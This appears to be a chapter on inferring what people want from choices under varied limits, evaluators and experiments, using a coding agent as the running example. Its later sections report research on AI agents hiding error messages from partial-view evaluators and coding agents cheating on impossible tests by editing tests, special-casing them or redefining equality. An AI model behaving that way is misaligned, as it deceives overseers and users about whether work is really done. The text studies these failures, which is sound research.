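Choices made without the restriction reveal $\Lambda$. If half of developers would use the large model when free to choose, the loss from removing it is $-\log(0.5)$, or 0.69. Suppose 50% use it under notice A and 43.8% under notice B. The log-odds differ by 0.25, so $\beta = 0.25/(0.4 \times 0.69)$, or about 0.9. The equation is linear because the notices change only the chance of losing a known amount and leave the values of later states unchanged.

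The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each model gives the same present reward under both notices.
- Each choice leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, apart from the possible restriction.
- People know the chance of a restriction and take it into account.
- The deployer knows or can estimate that chance, and can work out what people would choose when unrestricted.
- The noise in people's choices has a known distribution, and the lost option is worth something to them.

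Schneider doesn't need to assume the reward of a reference action to find $\beta$. Recovering the rest of the reward still requires that assumption.

A standard A/B test may not identify the discount factor. If the deployer permanently gives one group less access to the large model, the groups differ in every future session, and so do their state values. Schneider shows that such a permanent difference is not necessarily enough. A temporary difference can work if the deployer observes both its last period and the period after it.

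Both methods assume that people discount at a constant rate. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to the present, so rewards one, two and three steps ahead count for $b\delta$, $b\delta^2$ and $b\delta^3$, with $b$ below 1. Abbring and colleagues, in a 2020 draft that appeared in 2025, extend the moment condition to people who correctly foresee their own bias. Two exclusion restrictions usually leave a finite set of pairs $(b,\delta)$, but finite samples mostly determine the product $b\delta$. For example, the pairs $(0.6, 0.9)$ and $(0.675, 0.8)$ both give the next reward a weight of 0.54. They differ only from the second step on, where the weights are 0.486 and 0.432.

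Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who choose to restrict their own future options. A developer who expects to be tempted by quick patches might ask the deployer to disable them. This developer could also produce a negative $\beta$ in Schneider's formula, because they would prefer a higher chance of losing the option. Schneider treats a negative estimate as a sign that the model is wrong.

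### Forbidden or merely disliked

People may avoid an action because they dislike it or because a rule forbids it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how a known limit prevents an observer from telling these reasons apart. In their example, one of two actions has a reward higher by 2, so a softmax chooser would take it 88% of the time, but a cap limits it to 75%. Any reward difference of at least $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) fits this behaviour, but someone who ignored the cap would infer a difference of exactly $\ln 3$.

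A binding cap has the same effect as a penalty, here 0.90. If using the large model is the better action, no amount of data under this cap can distinguish developers who want to use the model more from those who already use it as much as they want. The table shows that raising the cap can distinguish them.

| Cap on the large model's share of jobs | Share used if it is better by 2 | Share used if it is better by 1.10 |
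|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 90% | 88% | 75% |
| No cap | 88% | 75% |

At 80%, the deployer learns that the old cap was holding some developers back. At 90%, the cap no longer binds, and the deployer can recover the full difference of 2 from the observed share. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove more generally that when a limit binds, the behaviour stays optimal if any positive multiple of the restricted cost is added to the reward. A limit that people don't reach creates no such ambiguity. The two also prove that a learned reward is guaranteed to predict behaviour under every cap, and under small changes in the transitions, only if it is correct up to a constant.

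A binding cap works like a penalty, so, like a known bonus, it can't supply the missing state values of softmax choosers.

So far the deployer has known the limit, but people often follow rules that nobody has told the deployer about, such as a company policy against letting an agent edit payment code. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *inverse constrained reinforcement learning* as the task of inferring such rules from behaviour. Many methods assume that the reward is already known, including the one in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). These methods therefore assume the distinction between rules and dislikes instead of inferring it, which doesn't help a deployer who is trying to learn the reward.

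Suppose developers never let the agent edit payment code in 1,000 choices where they could have. With 95% confidence, they would allow the edit less than 0.3% of the time. By the softmax formula, the edit is then either forbidden or at least 5.8 worse than the other options combined. The deployer could offer a known benefit worth 6 for making the edit. If the disadvantage is only 5.8, about 55% of developers will accept. If nobody accepts, the edit may be forbidden, but refusal of any finite offer can't prove this because the disadvantage may be larger than the benefit.

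Tasks can naturally make it beneficial to break a rule. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers constraints that forbid highly rewarding behaviour the expert could have chosen but didn't. When the demonstrations vary too little, this method tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, so the paper combines demonstrations from different tasks. For example, avoiding payment code is very weak evidence of a rule against editing it when a bug has nothing to do with payments, but much stronger evidence when the quickest repair is in that code. A single permitted edit to payment code disproves a total ban.

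Differences between people can also help. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups demonstrations by people's preferences and looks for constraints that all the groups share. This separates personal tastes from common rules, but a dislike that everyone shares would still look like a rule.

A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty but not a hard constraint. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) therefore argues that an explicit set of unsafe states is more useful than a penalty when safety is critical. An agent that has learned only a penalty for editing payment code might still edit it if the repair is valuable enough.

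Relaxing a limit to see what people do is sometimes too dangerous, and in those cases it is safer to ask about the limit. For example, a deployer shouldn't allow an agent to delete live customer data just to learn whether anyone wants that. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) points out that even a method that avoids live exploration during training can need examples from policies that might break the unknown constraint.

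### When people read a limit as advice

These experiments assume that a limit changes what people can do but not what they want or believe. But people may also infer something from a new limit. Developers who see a cap on the large model might conclude that the company wants small patches or that the model has become unreliable, and may then use the model less even on jobs where the cap doesn't bind.

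In the budget example, a developer might assume that slow repairs are careful and ask for more cases when each takes six minutes than when each takes three. That could produce the contradiction described earlier, and the deployer would at least know that something was wrong. Another developer might take the long wait as a hint that extra cases are unnecessary. They would ask for fewer cases when each takes six minutes, as the model predicts, and the deployer would misjudge how much a case is worth.

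The same can happen with the notices about the large model. Suppose the true discount factor is 0.5, but notice B also makes the model seem less reliable and lowers its present appeal by 0.11. The log-odds still fall by 0.25, and the deployer estimates a discount factor of 0.9. If the notice instead makes the model seem desirable and raises its present appeal by 0.3, the estimate is negative. Abbring and Daljord point out more generally that when an exclusion restriction is false, there may be no valid discount factor that fits the data, which exposes the error, or the wrong one may fit perfectly.

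Assigning the limits at random doesn't solve this problem, because each limit still carries a message. The deployer can explain that a cap is temporary and isn't a judgement about which patches are better, though people may not believe it. A cap that nobody would reach offers a partial check. If developers use the large model for 88% of jobs, the behavioural model predicts that a cap of 95% shouldn't change what they do. If their use falls anyway, they are responding to the message. This check can miss the problem because developers may read less into a loose cap than a tight one.

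## What does varying the evaluators reveal?

A deployer can also keep the task and the limits fixed and change who judges the result. Suppose one reviewer approves a patch after seeing the test results, and another rejects it after reading the code. They may disagree because they saw different information, because one of them made a mistake, or because they want different things from a patch. If only the first two reasons apply, the reviewers can still share an objective and the deployer can try to correct for the difference, but if they want different things, there is no shared objective to recover.

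In practice, evaluators often disagree for several reasons at once. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a review of research on how people label text, lists ambiguous material and unclear instructions among the causes.

### Reviewers who see only part of the work

The softmax model assumes that evaluators know what they are comparing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model, an evaluator sees an observation $o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid o)$ about which sequence of states $\vec s$ produced it. Let $G(\vec s)$ be the return of a sequence, meaning its discounted total reward. The evaluator compares the average returns under these beliefs, so with $\sigma = 1$ the log-odds of preferring $o$ to $o'$ are

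$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o)-(\mathbf{B}G)(o'),\qquad (\mathbf{B}G)(o)=\sum_{\vec s}B(\vec s\mid o)\,G(\vec s).$$

If the deployer knows the beliefs, unlimited choices reveal $\mathbf{B}G$ up to a constant. They reveal nothing about a change to $G$ that averages to zero under the belief attached to each observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity and write it as $\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, where $\ker\mathbf{B}$ contains the functions that average to zero under every belief and $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the return functions that some reward function can produce. They prove that feedback determines the return function up to a constant and an element of this linear subspace. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

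In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent hid errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the returns from these two outcomes. A return function that greatly rewards hiding errors still fits those choices if it lowers the return from ordinary success enough to keep the average the same. The ambiguity disappears in a second example, where the agent can print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

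Standard methods ignore the partial view and treat $\mathbf{B}G$ as $G$. Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads to a worse policy, the agent either makes its work look better than it is or sacrifices reward to make a good impression. They tested four versions of the two examples with a simulated evaluator. The standard method never found the best policy, while a method that used the evaluator's true beliefs found it in three cases, one of them by luck because some ambiguity remained.

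### Two reviewers with different views

Lang and colleagues consider a single evaluator. The following extension to two goes beyond their paper, but it takes only a few lines. Suppose both reviewers want the same return function $G$. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be their ambiguities, each enlarged to include the constants. The first reviewer's choices leave the candidates $G+A_1$, and the second's leave $G+A_2$. A candidate has to fit both, which leaves

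$$(G+A_1)\cap(G+A_2)=G+(A_1\cap A_2).$$

We have to add the constants before taking the intersection, because each reviewer's choices reveal only differences and the two constants may differ. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to any combination of feedback, where the feasible rewards are those that fit every piece of feedback.

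Suppose the coding agent's patches are equal in size and have reward $w_T T + w_B B$. One reviewer sees only the test results and believes that 90% of passing patches fix the bug and 20% of failing ones do. Choosing a passing patch over a failing one therefore raises the chance of a repair by 0.7, and the log-odds of that choice are $w_T+0.7w_B$. The other reviewer can tell from the code whether a patch fixes the bug, but doesn't see the test results. If this reviewer believes that 80% of correct patches pass and 30% of faulty ones do, the log-odds of choosing a correct patch over a faulty one are $0.5w_T+w_B$.

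Suppose the first reviewer chooses the passing patch 80% of the time and the second chooses the correct patch 88% of the time. The log-odds are then about 1.4 and 2. Each equation alone allows a line of weights, and the two lines cross only at $w_T=0$ and $w_B=2$. A deployer with only the first reviewer might have inferred a weight of 1.4 for tests and 0 for repairs, which fits that reviewer's choices just as well.

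The calculation also requires the deployer to know what the reviewers believe. If the deployer overestimates the first reviewer's trust in the tests, and assumes they believe a pass raises the chance of a repair by 0.9, the estimates become −0.73 for tests and 2.36 for repairs, and the deployer would conclude that people dislike passing tests. Lang and colleagues prove that when no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns, but what counts as small depends on how clearly the views differ. They also note that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, as this example does.

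*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) relaxes the need to know the evaluator's beliefs exactly. The deployer can use a broader model that "covers" the correct one, meaning that it includes the evaluator's true beliefs and values. If this broader model leaves no ambiguity, fitting it to the feedback still gives the right returns. But a broader model has more unknowns, which can leave ambiguity. In one of the paper's examples, there is no ambiguity if symmetrical situations must have the same reward, but there is if their rewards may differ. Similarly, a deployer who replaced the 0.7 above with an unknown number would cover every level of trust in the tests, but could no longer solve for the weights. The paper proposes building the broader model from the internal representations of an AI model adapted to mimic evaluators, but does not test this.

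Both reviewers must also share values. Suppose the first cares only about tests and the second only about repairs, each with a weight of 2. Both sets of log-odds are then 2, and the equations give weights of 0.92 and 1.54, which fit perfectly but which neither reviewer holds. The deployer can make the assumption safer by giving the same person different views of different patches, although someone who has just read a lot of faulty code may trust passing tests less.

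### Estimating mistakes without an answer key

Reviewers who see the same evidence can still make mistakes, and the deployer often has no correct answers to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed a similar problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, which shows how to estimate doctors' error rates when several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the patients' true conditions. Their model gives each patient a true condition and each doctor a probability of giving each answer for each condition. The algorithm estimates every patient's condition, uses those estimates to calculate the doctors' error rates, and uses the error rates to improve the estimates of the conditions. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

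This works because accurate raters agree with one another more often. Suppose half of the patches fix the bug, and reviewer $i$ judges either kind correctly with probability $p_i$. If the reviewers make mistakes independently, the share of patches on which reviewers $i$ and $j$ agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is $a_ia_j$, where $a_i=2p_i-1$. Three reviewers who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The deployer can recover the first reviewer's accuracy from agreement alone:

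$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}}=0.8,\qquad p_1=\frac{1+0.8}{2}=0.9.$$

With only the first two reviewers, the deployer would know that the product is 0.48 but not its two factors. Even with three, the deployer has to assume that reviewers generally do better than chance, because reviewers who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree equally often. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves a similar result for experts who compare outputs. The experts' choices identify the shared reward and each expert's reliability up to a constant and one overall change of sign.

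In practice, the deployer won't know what share of patches work, and reviewers may miss faults more often than they reject good patches. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, count the unknowns for medical tests. Three tests on one population have seven unknowns: the share of sick animals and two error rates per test. The eight possible patterns of results give seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate them. Two tests are also enough if they are used on two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six unknowns and six frequencies.

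A deployer with only two reviewers can therefore estimate their error rates by giving them both easy and hard jobs. This requires each reviewer to be equally accurate on both kinds of job, but Lewis and Torgerson warn that a test's accuracy depends on the population. They add that the method can perform very poorly when the populations have similar rates of disease. If two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the model needs an extra unknown for each such dependence, and the experimenter needs more tests or populations to estimate these unknowns.

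Rater-error models can be wrong in other ways too. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model is misspecified when quality varies continuously rather than falling into a few classes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that give each annotator (a person who labels data) a separate noise level, but one number can't represent someone who is careful about security and careless about style. The most important problem is that these models assume a correct answer exists, so if a minority of reviewers want something different, the model will treat them as inaccurate.

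Evaluators' mistakes can also help distinguish between objectives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers training in which the evaluator is never wrong. In that case, an agent rewarded for the truth receives the same rewards as one rewarded for matching the evaluator's beliefs. To tell these objectives apart, the deployer needs cases where they know the evaluator is wrong.

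### Asking the same person twice

Suppose half of the coding agent's users care only about tests and half care only about repairs, each with a weight of 2. On the task with weak tests, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose the patch that merely passes, so 50% of all users choose it. The total would also be 50% if every user gave tests and repairs a weight of 1 each. The two populations make the same choices on ordinary tasks as well, so a deployer who pools anonymous choices can't tell a divided population from one in which everyone weighs tests and repairs equally.

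*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two options reveal only the average preference. An even split could mean that each person picks at random, that two camps firmly disagree, or that people have no preference and the interface forces them to choose. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice shows how much of the disagreement persists.

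To measure this, code the answers as +1 and −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{different}}-D_{\text{same}}=\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two people give different answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. In the example, two people disagree half the time in either population. If everyone is indifferent, people also contradict themselves half the time, so $\tau=0$. In the divided population, they contradict themselves only 21% of the time, so $\tau=0.58$.

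In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could identify when to average out noise, when to personalise and when to ask for more information. The rule did little better than chance when it used only anonymous choices, but it reliably identified all three cases when it also used repeats and abstentions.

The method assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their stable preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people sometimes give an answer when they have no underlying preference. A developer who remembers such an answer and repeats it will appear to have a firm view. The deployer can reduce this problem by waiting before asking again.

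People who want the same thing can still disagree persistently because they have seen different evidence. For example, a reviewer who always runs the program will consistently disagree with one who never does. The deployer can show both of them the same evidence and see whether they still disagree. If they do, the likely explanations are different values or a stable bias in judgement, and asking them repeatedly won't distinguish the two.

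### When people want different things

Disagreements over taste are common in the data used to train language models. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They found diverging preferences in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. They then classified the causes in a sample of these disagreements from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per pair. Response length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, vague requests to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. This suggests that such errors explain only a minority of disagreements, although the classification depends on how the researchers read each example.

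Zhang and colleagues trained standard reward models on the two datasets and found that the models scored one response higher than the other by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's answer, not just the majority's. Models that predicted a distribution of rewards were better at identifying pairs of responses that annotators disagreed about.

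Averaging can produce an objective that nobody holds. In the divided population above, the pooled choices give tests and repairs a weight of 1 each. An agent with those weights is indifferent between passing the tests and fixing the bug, but every user strongly prefers one or the other. Serving the two groups separately avoids this problem if the agent can tell which group a user belongs to. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

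Pooled comparisons don't always recover the average reward either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when annotators differ in ways the developer doesn't record, standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives. This gives too little weight to people with strong preferences. Suppose 60% of users prefer a quick patch by 3 and 40% prefer a thorough one by 10. The thorough patch is worth 2.2 more on average, but 57% of choices go to the quick one. In an example from the paper, the learned reward underweights a minority of low-income students who badly need information about Pell Grants, a form of American student aid.

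Borda count also depends on which options people compare. Suppose three developers rank three patches A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Patch A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but across all comparisons A wins six times and B wins seven, so the learned reward puts B first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that methods for training language models inherit this weakness. If the deployer leaves out C, which is nobody's favourite, A comes first. When people want different things, a deployer who chooses the most informative comparisons may therefore also change whose preferences prevail.

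### Strict and lenient reviewers

Economists also use differences between officials to estimate the effects of officials' decisions, a method they call an examiner design. For example, some judges release most defendants before trial, while others detain most of them. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the choice of judge affects a defendant's chance of detention but is unrelated to the defendant's characteristics. Economists can then estimate the effect of detention by comparing defendants assigned to lenient judges with those assigned to strict ones.

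A deployer could use it to learn whether the people who approve patches apply the standard that users want. Comparing approved patches with rejected ones would mislead, since reviewers tend to reject the worse ones. Instead, the deployer assigns reviewers at random, so that harder jobs don't go to stricter people. Suppose lenient reviewers approve 70% of patches and strict ones approve 50%. A month later, users report that their problem is solved in 62% of the lenient reviewers' jobs and 58% of the strict reviewers' jobs. The estimated effect of approval is

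$$\frac{0.62-0.58}{0.70-0.50}=0.2.$$

Approval raises the chance of a solved problem by 20 percentage points for borderline patches, the ones that lenient reviewers would approve and strict reviewers would reject. If solved problems are what users want, the strict standard is too strict for these patches. The estimate doesn't apply to patches that every reviewer would approve or reject.

The exclusion restriction here is that the reviewer affects the outcome only through the decision to approve or reject. It fails if strict reviewers also write helpful comments, or if their reviews take so long that users find another solution.

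Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced the other assumption, monotonicity, in 1994. It requires that lenient reviewers would approve every patch that strict reviewers would approve. Suppose instead that the lenient reviewers are relaxed about size but strict about security. They approve 25% of patches that the others would reject, and reject 5% that the others would approve. If approval raises the chance of a solved problem by 10 points for the larger group and 50 points for the smaller one, the effects cancel:

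$$\frac{0.25\times0.1-0.05\times0.5}{0.20}=0.$$

The deployer would conclude that approval makes no difference, when in fact it helps in both groups.

Monotonicity is plausible when reviewers have the same information and values and differ only in how strict they are. It will often fail when their information or values differ. A deployer can check this more easily than a court can, because it can have both kinds of reviewer judge the same patches. Repeated judgements would show whether any reversals are just noise.

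### When the evaluators are AI models

AI models can review many more patches than people can, but they often make the same mistakes. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they provide about as much independent information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. This number can't exceed $1/\bar\rho$ however many similar judges the deployer adds.

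*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better answer is known. The table shows the results for the same 400 pairs. The ten open-weight judges are five models, each used with two prompts.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
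| Open-weight models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The best models made fewer errors, but they shared more of them, even when they came from different companies. Adding weaker models doubled the effective number of judges but did not beat the majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok. Shared errors can also make weak evidence look strong. Hossain and colleagues simulated tests of which responses were better, using 100 pairs each time. In 28% of tests on one type of question, the difference was statistically significant only if they counted every judge's vote as independent.

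Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar problem when nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The test used 1,000 items, each with labels from 100 people. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. Some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli counts any departure from the human majority as an error and deliberately included many items that divide people.

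Dawid and Skene's method and weighting judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panels and independent judges. The agreement formula shows how such methods can fail. Suppose three AI reviewers are each right 70% of the time, but two are copies of one model and agree on every patch. Each copy agrees with the third reviewer on 58% of patches. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for the copies and 58% for the third reviewer. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI annotators in which assuming independence leads to the opposite of the correct label.

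An evaluator may also miss errors that it shares with the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI judges pass wrong answers they would have given themselves, which inflates the scores of models less accurate than the judge. An AI reviewer may therefore approve a coding agent's faulty patch because both made the same false assumption. Choosing a different kind of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and models built specifically for such decisions also make correlated errors.

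Changing what an AI evaluator sees may therefore be more useful than adding another model. A second model that sees the same test results will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, while a model that reads the code can provide different evidence. The deployer still needs human judgements to find out whether either model's evaluations match what users want. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

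## When must the variation be random?

To identify a reward, the deployer needs informative variation, meaning conditions in which rival objectives predict different choices. Random assignment makes the people and jobs comparable across those conditions. An experiment can have informative variation without random assignment, or the reverse.

Randomly assigning users to two ordinary tasks makes the groups comparable, but their choices on either task won't show whether they want passing tests or repaired bugs. A task with weak tests can show this, because a patch can pass them without repairing the bug. But if the deployer gives that task only to volunteers, the volunteers may be unusual. Suppose 80% of users care only about tests and 20% care only about repairs, each with a weight of 2, and all the volunteers come from the 20%. Only 12% of the volunteers would take the patch that passes without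 repairing the bug, so the deployer would conclude that users give tests no weight. With random assignment, 73% of users given the task would have taken that patch.

### Two reviewers who only look different

Ana and Ben review patches for the coding agent. Each of them approves 90% of patches for easy jobs and 50% of patches for hard ones. But 80% of Ana's jobs are easy and only 20% of Ben's are, so their overall approval rates are

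$$\text{Ana: } 0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=82\%,\qquad \text{Ben: } 0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.5=58\%.$$

A deployer who looked only at these totals would think Ana was 24 points more lenient. In the softmax model, that is a difference of 1.2 in how much the two reviewers value an approved patch, although they have the same standards. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both who reviews a patch and whether that person approves it.

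Statisticians describe the problem with potential outcomes. Each patch has two: whether Ana would approve it, $Y(\text{Ana})$, and whether Ben would, $Y(\text{Ben})$. The effect of sending the patch to Ana instead of Ben is the difference between them. If only one person reviews each patch, the deployer never sees both. The gap in the log is

$$E[Y(\text{Ana})\mid\text{Ana's}]-E[Y(\text{Ben})\mid\text{Ben's}]=\underbrace{E[Y(\text{Ana})-Y(\text{Ben})\mid\text{Ana's}]}_{0}+\underbrace{E[Y(\text{Ben})\mid\text{Ana's}]-E[Y(\text{Ben})\mid\text{Ben's}]}_{0.82-0.58}.$$

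The zero term is the reviewer's real effect on Ana's patches, since Ben would also have approved 82% of them. The rest of the difference is selection. If the deployer assigns patches at random, Ana's patches resemble Ben's and the selection term is zero on average. With equal numbers of easy and hard jobs, both reviewers would approve 70%.

The deployer could also remove the false gap by comparing Ana and Ben separately on easy and hard jobs. This works if the deployer has recorded difficulty and everything else that influenced both the assignment and the decision. A manager who sends Ben the jobs that "look risky" may be using cues that nobody wrote down. Random assignment balances those cues too.

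Having both reviewers judge every patch would be better still, because it reveals both potential outcomes and makes random assignment unnecessary. But this doesn't work when one condition changes how a person responds to the other. For example, a user who has just seen a patch fail can't judge it as if they hadn't. In such cases, the deployer has to show each condition to different users, or at least randomise the order.

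### When people can ignore their assignment

A deployer can assign reviewers to read the code, but it often can't make them do it. Suppose it invites a random half of them to read it. Of the uninvited reviewers, 20% read the code, and the group as a whole rejects 30% of patches. Of the invited reviewers, 60% read the code, and the group as a whole rejects 34%.

Comparing people who read the code with people who didn't would bring confounding back, since reviewers who read code unprompted may be stricter to begin with. The deployer can instead treat the invitation like the assignment to lenient or strict reviewers, and divide the change in rejections by the change in reading. Economists call the invitation an instrument. The estimated effect of reading the code is

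$$\frac{0.34-0.30}{0.60-0.20}=0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. Imbens and Angrist's 1994 result shows whose effect this is. As with the lenient and strict reviewers, the deployer has to assume an exclusion restriction (the invitation affects rejections only by getting people to read the code) and monotonicity (nobody reads the code only when they are *not* invited). The other two conditions, random assignment and an invitation that gets more people to read, hold here.

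Reviewers then fall into three groups. The table gives rejection rates that would produce the totals above.

| Reviewers | Share of reviewers | Rejections if not invited | Rejections if invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code either way | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Read it only if invited | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Never read it | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 30% | 34% |

The invitation changes nothing for people who always or never read the code, so the whole 4-point rise must come from the 40% who read it only when invited. The average effect on them is therefore 10 points, which economists call a local average treatment effect. Comparing readers with non-readers among the uninvited would have given 25 points.

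The deployer knows how large the group is but can't list its members, because someone who reads the code after an invitation might have read it anyway. The estimate also doesn't predict what would happen if a new rule forced the other 40% to read. And if the invitation makes reviewers more suspicious, the exclusion restriction fails. If suspicion alone raises rejections by 2 points, for example, the effect of reading is only 5 points, but the data would look the same.

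Some decisions don't require the instrument. A deployer who only wants to know whether to send invitations can use the 4-point difference, which relies on random assignment but not on the exclusion restriction or monotonicity.

### Moving the coin

Researchers have used similar contrasts to find out what a trained agent pursues. The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles competently.

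They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Randomising just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and randomising more helped further. Moving the coin to any one new place would have separated the two goals, but with random placement, no fixed location predicts the reward. If every moved coin had been in the middle, an agent could have learned to check the middle and then run to the end.

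The 2% figure is not a general rule. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins uniformly in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the corner of a maze and widened the region where it could appear, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

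Scores can mislead here because an agent running to the end of a level will hit some coins by accident. The standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59% of levels with random placement, which could mean it was aiming for the coin or collecting it in passing. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it. A comparison can rule out an objective only if that objective would lead to different behavior in it, so they also ran extra experiments to distinguish "go right" from "go to the wall", since the coin had always been next to a wall.

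The experimenters wrote the reward for the coin, so they already knew the intended goal. Their results show which goal the training produced. If they had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level, the same behaviour would have counted as a success.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates a contrast for coding agents like the one in the task with weak tests. It takes standard programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes one expected value, so that a function that should return 2 has to return 3 to pass. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts another one. *ImpossibleBench* tells agents to put the specification first, so it counts any pass as cheating, because passing requires breaking the instructions.

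GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks built from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks built from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter problems. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

The instructions strongly affected how often the models cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent stop and flag the problem for a person reduced GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. These rates therefore describe a model under particular instructions, and we can't read them as fixed weights that the model gives to tests and specifications.

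The changes that create an artificial contrast can also break the tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark but left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the changes had broken the test files, for example by stopping them from compiling. An agent that fails such a task may have been honest, or may have tried to cheat and been unable to.

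*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 later preregistered experiments on tasks of this kind, which changed the conditions around the faulty test. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In another experiment, single agents with an empty record of past work cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 cases without that sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

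Vaid's agents were copies of released models with fixed weights. An experimenter can give identical copies the same problem under two conditions and see both potential outcomes, apart from the randomness in a model's output. Nobody can do that with a person, so random assignment matters more in experiments on users.

Even with identical agents, the experimenter has to control the condition. When teams built up their own shared record of work, 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. But some records may have contained only honest work because the problem was harder to cheat on. When Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, going from none to one raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. This 52-point increase is large, but well short of the 90-point gap within the teams. The two experiments may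 also have differed in other ways.

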